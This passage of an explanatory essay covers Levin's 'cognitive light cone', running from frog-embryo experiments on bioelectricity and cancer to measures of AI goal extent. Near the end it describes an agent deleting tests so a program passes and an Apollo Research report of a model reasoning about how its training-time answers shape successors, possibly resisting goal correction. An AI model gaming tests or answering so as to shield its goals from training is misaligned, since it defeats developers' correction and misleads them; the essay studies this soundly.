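These changes are in percentage points. In relative terms, blocking junctions on the opposite side prevented about 45% of the tumours. The researchers also added a protein that forms permanently open junctions. This raised incidence by 6.4 to 11.4 points when they added it away from the KRAS cells or throughout the body. Adding it on the same side as KRAS lowered incidence slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

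If isolation causes cancer, blocking junctions should have produced more tumours and opening them fewer. Mostly, the opposite happened. Chernet and colleagues suggested treating cancer by isolating the cells that carry the cancer gene, whereas in 2019 Levin raised the possibility of treating it by reconnecting them.

They propose that the left and right sides of the embryo exchange a signal that slows cell division, with voltage rising and falling alternately on the two sides as each responds to the other's signal. In their model, H7 prevents cells from detecting this signal, and the cells compensate by sending 50% more of it. If H7 is on the side opposite KRAS, the KRAS cells receive 50% more of the signal, which the model converts into a 50% drop in tumours, from 35% to 17.5%. If H7 is on the same side as KRAS, a separate local effect prevents a fifth of the tumours, which gives 28%. With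 H7 on both sides, the KRAS cells can't respond to the extra signal, so only the local effect remains and the result is again 28%.

The close match is not very strong evidence, because the researchers built the model to explain these results. The model also assumes that extra open junctions among the KRAS cells increase tumours by a fifth, although the experiment found a slight decrease. The researchers also infer a signal between the sides because injecting KRAS on both raised incidence only to 44.9%. Two independent injections, each with a 35% chance of causing a tumour, would give 58%. But the shortfall could also arise without a signal if some embryos are more susceptible than others.

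One new test did support the model. If the signal travels between left and right, blocking junctions on the opposite side along the back-to-belly axis should have little effect. Incidence in that arrangement was 32.4%, close to the 35% in controls, whereas it was 20.5% when H7 and KRAS were on opposite sides of the left-right axis. This is good evidence that distant tissue influences tumour formation, as Levin's account predicts, but it doesn't show that tumours form because cells have lost contact with that tissue.

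### When coupling helps and when it harms

Other evidence also suggests that lost coupling promotes cancer. Chernet and colleagues cite a study in which mice lacking one gap-junction protein developed spontaneous liver tumours 25 times as often as usual. They also note that most clinically important tumour cells make less gap-junction protein than normal cells, and that patients tend to do worse when their cancer cells are isolated. But the pattern can reverse as a cancer progresses. Melanoma cells make little of one gap-junction protein while in the skin and more of it when they detach, which may help them connect with blood vessels and spread.

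Riol, Cervera and colleagues (2021), in *Cell Systems Bioelectricity*, a modelling study that Levin co-authored, suggest one reason why coupling could have opposite effects. They simulated a patch of depolarized cells surrounded by normally polarized ones. Every cell had the same ion channels and could settle at either voltage. In simplified form, the voltage V of cell i changed according to:

C × dVᵢ/dt = −(current through the cell's own channels) + Σ Gᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

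C is the cell's capacity to store charge, and Gᵢⱼ is the conductance of the junctions between cell i and its neighbour j. The last term moves each cell's voltage towards those of its neighbours. At the edge of the patch, this helps the surrounding tissue restore a normal voltage, but inside the patch it helps the depolarized cells keep one another depolarized. Lowering the conductance could therefore weaken the effect inside the patch enough for the surrounding tissue to normalize the patch, but lowering it too far left the surrounding tissue unable to do so. The model shows that more coupling doesn't always favour healthy tissue, though it leaves out the chemical signals that also pass through gap junctions.

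### Tumours as networks

Recent reviews make it harder still to describe cancer cells as isolated. Desoyer and colleagues describe tumours as electrically coupled systems. In breast cancer cells, for example, researchers have recorded waves of voltage change that are absent from non-cancerous breast cells. Burchett Darantiere, Lay and Datta (2026), in *The electrical tumor microenvironment*, describe gliomas, brain tumours whose cells form synapses with neurons. The resulting currents spread through coupled tumour cells and promote growth. Some of the tumour cells also produce rhythmic bursts of calcium that help keep the others alive.

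A tumour like this is a group of cells, and perhaps a self by Levin's definition if the group works towards a goal of its own. McMillen and colleagues, who include Levin, suggest that tumours may be a pathological return to multicellularity, a kind of new organ. In that case, the cells have left one group for another, and their self has not shrunk to a single cell. A tumour's cone may well still be smaller than a body's. But if both isolated cells and coupled tumours count as shrinkage, we can't judge the size of a cone by the amount of coupling.

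### Explanations that don't require a self

The frog experiments are good evidence that voltage affects tumours. The evidence that lost coupling causes cancer is mixed and seems to vary with the tissue and the stage of the disease. None of the experiments measured whether a cancer cell has a smaller cone, and several ordinary mechanisms could account for their results.

According to Desoyer and colleagues, depolarization rearranges charged fats in the cell membrane, which brings K-Ras proteins together and activates a pathway that promotes growth. Hyperpolarization might therefore suppress KRAS tumours simply by weakening the signal from KRAS. This can't explain why changing the voltage of distant cells also works, but Levin's laboratory has found a possible chemical route involving butyrate, a small molecule that changes which genes are active by inhibiting enzymes called histone deacetylases.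 Voltage could affect tumours by altering the supply of butyrate to cells, although how the signal travels through the embryo is still unclear. Serotonin is a likely messenger for the pigment cells.

The standard evolutionary account of cancer doesn't require a change of goal either. Cells with mutations that help them divide or survive leave more descendants, so those mutations become more common over time. Selection can favour these cells even if they eventually kill the body they depend on. This explains why cancer appears short-sighted and why tumours evolve resistance to drugs. It doesn't explain how genetically normal pigment cells became invasive in the experiments, but those experiments don't show that human cancers usually begin that way.

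Voltage is also a poor measure of whether a cell has left the group. Desoyer and colleagues put most cancer cells between about −10 and −50 millivolts and most non-dividing cells between −50 and −90. But embryonic and stem cells also tend to be depolarized, even though embryonic cells work together to build a body. The effects of voltage also vary. In one study of breast cancer cells, hyperpolarization made them more invasive and depolarization made them less invasive.

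A chemical mechanism doesn't rule out a description in terms of goals, but by Levin's own test the cone should predict something the mechanism alone does not. For example, researchers could use light to normalize a growth in a tadpole's tail, then cut the tail nearby and see whether the formerly cancerous cells help rebuild it. The 2016 study checked whether growths had disappeared and whether gene activity had returned to normal. Those results don't show whether the cells had resumed building a larger structure.

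### From tadpoles towards patients

By late 2026, doctors were using electric fields to treat some cancers, but not in a way that tests Levin's account. Burchett Darantiere and colleagues describe devices that apply weak fields alternating 100,000 to 300,000 times a second. US regulators have approved them for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and for mesothelioma and the most common type of lung cancer. They recently added pancreatic cancer, after a large trial found that patients lived longer when they received the fields with chemotherapy. The fields may affect membrane voltage, but they may also disrupt cell division, damage DNA or make cells more permeable. Electrical diagnosis has also advanced, but the Nevisense device detects melanoma by measuring how skin tissue opposes an alternating current, not the voltage of its cells.

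Attempts to control the membrane voltage of human cancer cells are at a much earlier stage. In *Wireless Bioelectronic Modulation of Membrane Potential in Glioblastoma Using Carbon Nanotube Porins* (2026), Groualle, Onion and colleagues inserted tiny carbon tubes into glioblastoma cells in a dish and applied an electric field. The cells came from the invasive edge and the core of one patient's tumour. The tubes and the field changed the voltage of both types of cell. Metabolic activity fell in the edge cells when the researchers combined the tubes with the field, but rose in the core cells with the field alone.

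Desoyer and colleagues conclude that, apart from alternating fields, most treatments aimed at membrane voltage have not progressed beyond laboratory models. Drugs that act on ion channels could also harm the heart and nervous system, which rely on the same kinds of channels. The tadpole treatment wouldn't transfer directly to patients either. Channelrhodopsin hyperpolarizes frog embryo cells because the embryos live in very dilute water, so positive ions flow out when the channel opens. Mammalian neurons sit in much saltier fluid, so sodium flows in and the same kind of channel depolarizes them.

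## Applying the cone to AI agents

Levin meant the cone to cover machines from the start. In 2019 he wrote that artificial selves, whether in software or engineered tissue, could have cones of every possible shape. The definition sets no upper limit on a cone's size. Levin thought the human cone was unlikely to be the largest possible, so he expected AI or biomedical enhancement to eventually produce much larger selves.

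### A homeostatic core

Levin's most specific conjecture about AI was that significant general AI might be impossible until machines, like living things, are homeostatic at their core. An animal is easy to motivate with reward or punishment because it has conditions it needs to maintain, but Levin asked how anyone would punish a machine.

By late 2026, AI had advanced a long way without such a core. Developers train a language model by adjusting its numerical weights, first to predict text and then to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This answers Levin's question about punishment in a practical sense, since a low score changes the weights, making the model less likely to repeat what it did. The model doesn't have to keep anything about itself within a livable range. Yet models have solved open mathematical problems, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person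 a day or more.

A defender of the conjecture could reply that these systems still aren't general AI. Levin didn't define the term, so the strict claim may survive, but we can no longer infer much from it about what a machine without homeostasis can't do. A defender could also reply that training is a kind of homeostasis. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), a paper Levin co-authored, compares biological stress to a loss function, which measures the gap between a model's output and the desired output. But if training counts, almost every trained system has a homeostatic core, and the conjecture rules out almost nothing. Also, a thermostat keeps correcting itself for as long as it runs, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed once training ends.

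Levin's position seems to have softened by 2026. Pezzulo and Levin call autonomy, which includes the ability to sustain oneself, a precondition for everything else in organisms "but not necessarily in artificial systems".

### Robot cancer

Most robots consist of reliable components with no goals of their own. In his 2019 paper, Levin argued that robots need competent, goal-seeking parts to become highly adaptable, and predicted that such parts would occasionally abandon the machine's goal for their own, as he thinks cancer cells do. He suggested that the lack of such parts explains why both highly adaptable robots and "robot cancer" are unknown. In 2026, Pezzulo and Levin still considered robot cancer a problem for the future, because engineers use layers of abstraction and error correction to keep components from acting independently.

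A single artificial neuron has no set point to defend, so language models weaken the idea that adaptable machines need goal-seeking parts, at least outside robotics. But developers now also combine language models into teams of agents, each of which can pursue a goal. If a lead agent tells another agent to make a program pass its tests, and the second agent deletes the tests, this looks a little like defection, but a badly chosen instruction explains it just as well. In Levin's account, a cancer cell returns to goals that its ancestors had before they formed bodies, whereas the agent has no earlier independent life to return to. To make the comparison with cancer convincing, researchers would need to find agents that persistently pursue an aim nobody gave them at the expense of the team's.

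### Intelligence as care

Doctor and colleagues go beyond the 2019 paper by making concern for others a driver of intelligence. They define stress as the gap between current and optimal conditions, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify and seek that relief. An agent that starts monitoring other beings' states as well as its own has more stress to detect and more problems to solve. Doctor and colleagues conclude that widening an agent's care expands its intelligence.

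Their extreme case is the Bodhisattva vow, a Buddhist commitment to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient life. In their view, making this commitment is enough to turn a finite cone into an infinite one. They suggest that AI may need a similarly radical expansion of its goals to become generally intelligent.

A person who takes the vow still has limited powers, so Doctor and colleagues distinguish two cones. The physical light cone contains the states that an agent can reach, and the care light cone contains the states that it cares about, whether or not it can reach them. A chess player who has lost both rooks and the queen might still hope for a checkmate that requires those pieces. That checkmate is inside the player's care cone but outside the physical one. The physical cone can also contain states that the care cone doesn't, such as a checkmate too many moves away for the player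 to foresee.

This distinction is useful, but it makes a large care cone very easy to get. A developer could add "care for all sentient beings forever" to a language model's instructions without making the model any better at finding out what those beings need. If making the commitment is enough, the cone measures only what an agent declares, but if the agent must also act on it, a vow alone can't make the cone infinite. Doctor and colleagues also write that goals cease to exist when a care cone covers every possible state, which is hard to reconcile with universal care as the largest goal.

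Doctor and colleagues also argue that harmful aims have smaller cones. Someone who vows to subjugate everyone for personal pleasure is limited by one person's fairly predictable desires. A harder case is Māra, a Buddhist figure of evil who wants to stop all beings from awakening and gains nothing personally. They reply that Māra only wants to preserve the status quo, which takes less measuring and changing than helping everyone. But in Levin's own account, holding a state steady against disturbances is the basic form of a goal. To block every route to awakening, Māra would have to keep track of every being, much as a Bodhisattva would.

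### Five principles from biology

Pezzulo and Levin consider how to build AI rather than what it should care about. They start from a definition of intelligence attributed to the psychologist William James: the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means. They call this flexibility and add a second ability, scalability, which means taking on new kinds of problems and goals. They draw five design principles from how organisms achieve both.

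| Principle | Example in organisms | Contrast with most AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A bacterium looks for food without anyone assigning the task | Developers choose the data, tasks and rewards |
| Growth from active parts | Cells that can act alone build a body together | A central program controls passive hardware |
| Continuous rebuilding | Some animals keep abilities through metamorphosis | Learning new skills can erase old ones |
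| Use of physical constraints | Gravity and the shape of the legs do some of the work of walking | Few mainstream designs use such constraints |
| Pervasive signalling | A tail grafted to a salamander's side slowly becomes a limb | Designers mostly fix the connections and learning rules in advance |

According to the paper, Levin's laboratory receives sponsored research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to develop AI inspired by biology but not modelled on brains. The company could therefore benefit if other developers adopt these principles. This is a reason to check the contrast with current AI carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

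Pezzulo and Levin write that the flexibility and scalability of organisms remain "largely unparalleled" in AI, but add that this is changing rapidly. The claim about flexibility is out of date for mathematics and software. When a model solves an open mathematical problem, it can't be copying a known solution. The contrast is more accurate for bodies. Tadpoles with eyes on their tails can learn from what they see, even though those eyes connect to the spinal cord rather than the brain. Language models don't rebuild their own hardware or adapt to such drastic changes in it.

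The claim about self-set goals also partly holds, because developers still choose most of what models learn and do. This may not be a defect, since a company that uses an agent to fix its software usually wants it to pursue the company's goals. Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that greater autonomy raises ethical questions, but their paper doesn't explore them.

Goals can also appear without anyone choosing them. Pezzulo and Levin cite work suggesting that simple sorting algorithms can show competence at goals that their code doesn't specify. In *Ingressing Minds* (2026), Levin traces some goals, in both organisms and machines, to non-physical patterns. The cone doesn't depend on this view, because an observer can estimate how far a goal extends without knowing where it came from.

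### A week-long software project

This hypothetical example doesn't come from Levin's work. On Monday, a company asks a language-model agent to move its billing system to a new database by Friday without losing any customer records. At least five quantities could be taken for the size of the agent's cone.

| Quantity | In this example |
|---|---|
| What the agent can know about | The company's code, plus centuries of history and distant galaxies from its training |
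| How long it retains information | Hours in its working memory, or years in the notes it saves |
| What its tools can affect | Invoices for customers in 40 countries |
| How long a task it can finish | Probably somewhat less than this one |
| Whose goal it serves, and how far that goal extends | The company's goal of sending correct invoices for years |

The agent's knowledge of galaxies is irrelevant to the project, so it adds nothing to the size of the goal. Memory matters more, but the goal can outlast the agent's working memory. If that memory fills up on Wednesday, a new copy can read the saved notes and continue, much as tissue repair continues after individual cells die. Access to 40 countries' invoices belongs to the physical light cone described by Doctor and colleagues. That access shows how much damage a mistake could do, even if the agent's only aim is to finish by Friday.

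Task length is the easiest of these quantities to mistake for the size of a goal, partly because there are good measurements of it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. If the billing project would take a skilled person 40 hours and resembles METR's tasks, even the best of these models would probably fail more often than it succeeded. An agent using a later model with a 40-hour horizon would have an even chance of finishing the project, but the project's goal would be no larger than before.

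Task length can also be much greater or much smaller than goal extent. Fixing a program for a demonstration this afternoon might take a skilled person 27 hours and an AI model much less, but the goal extends only to this afternoon. Scheduling a payment for 2056 takes a minute, but its goal is thirty years away.

The company wants correct invoices for years, but the agent might be working only to pass Friday's tests. To find out, researchers could plant a fault that doesn't affect those tests but will corrupt records on 31 December. They would put it where the agent would notice it but expect no reviewer to look. If the agent consistently repaired such faults, that would be evidence that its goal extended at least to the end of the year. If it ignored them, its goal might end on Friday, or it might have decided that the repair was outside its instructions. Researchers could separate these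 explanations by explicitly allowing such repairs in some trials. The experiment wouldn't show whether the goal was the agent's own or was set by someone else, as a thermostat's is, but Levin's definition doesn't require that distinction.

### When a goal extends beyond the task

A goal that extends too far can be a safety problem even when the task is short. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

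A model has no reason to influence its successors if its goal ends with the current training exercise, but if the goal extends further, the model may have a reason to give answers that prevent training from changing that goal. Such answers would make the goal hard for developers to correct and could mislead them about what it is. The cone can at least describe this difference, but a time horizon can't reveal it, because the exercise might take only a minute either way.

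A model can mention its successors without acting for their sake, so reasoning about the future isn't enough to show that its goals extend that far. Researchers could tell the model in some trials that its answers won't affect training, and see whether its behaviour changes. If the model believes them and behaves the same way, concern for future models probably isn't guiding its answers.

### Measures built for AI

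*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a measure specifically for AI agents, which rates them from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without oversight. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its environment, and physical environments count for more than simulated ones. The other two dimensions are goal complexity and generality, where generality is the range of tasks the agent can handle.

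Goal complexity is a different measure from the size of a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a goal complexity score of 4 to both Waymo's driverless car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools. The car scores 4 because it plans a route, avoids obstacles and balances safety against speed and comfort, but its goal is usually a destination in the same city, less than an hour or two away. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using task length as a proxy for goal complexity, which is reasonable because complex goals tend to require more steps. Task length wouldn't work as a proxy for how far away a goal is in space or time.

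MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, had earlier proposed a measure of how strongly a system pursues a particular goal. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, compares two ways of predicting the system's choices:

MEG = average log-probability when predicting from the goal − average log-probability when guessing at random

The prediction from the goal assumes whatever level of competence fits the system best, and otherwise treats its choices as random. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

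MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its MEG for tomorrow is at least as high as its MEG for next week. Researchers can therefore look for evidence of a distant goal in its nearer effects. But this also makes it hard to tell how far the goal extends along the cone's time axis. If next week's state repeats tomorrow's, an agent that cares only about tomorrow has the same MEG for both.

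MEG is also difficult to use with language models. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a grid of 40 squares, and warn that the calculation may be impractical for much larger problems. Measuring a language model against its own text reveals very little, because any system that always gives the same output in the same situation can get the maximum score for the goal of producing that output.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse seeking cheese might want a particular piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and researchers must choose a description of its goal before they can calculate a score. Adding a second mouse makes the calculation harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. The calculations can then grow exponentially with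 the number of possible decisions.

Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. The test was fairly narrow, because the classifiers used only the raw weights and not the networks' responses to inputs.

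Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying how agents behave in realistic simulations instead of trying to identify goals inside them. The billing experiment could work this way. Researchers could learn whether the agent repairs faults that matter only in December without finding the single correct description of its goal. They would still choose which faults to plant, so the resulting cone would partly depend on their choices.

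The company could use such a cone to see how far ahead the agent's goal extends, which none of these other measures shows directly. But it couldn't use the cone to decide whether to trust the agent, because an agent that works to keep invoices accurate for ten years could have a cone the same size as one that works to overcharge the same customers for ten years.
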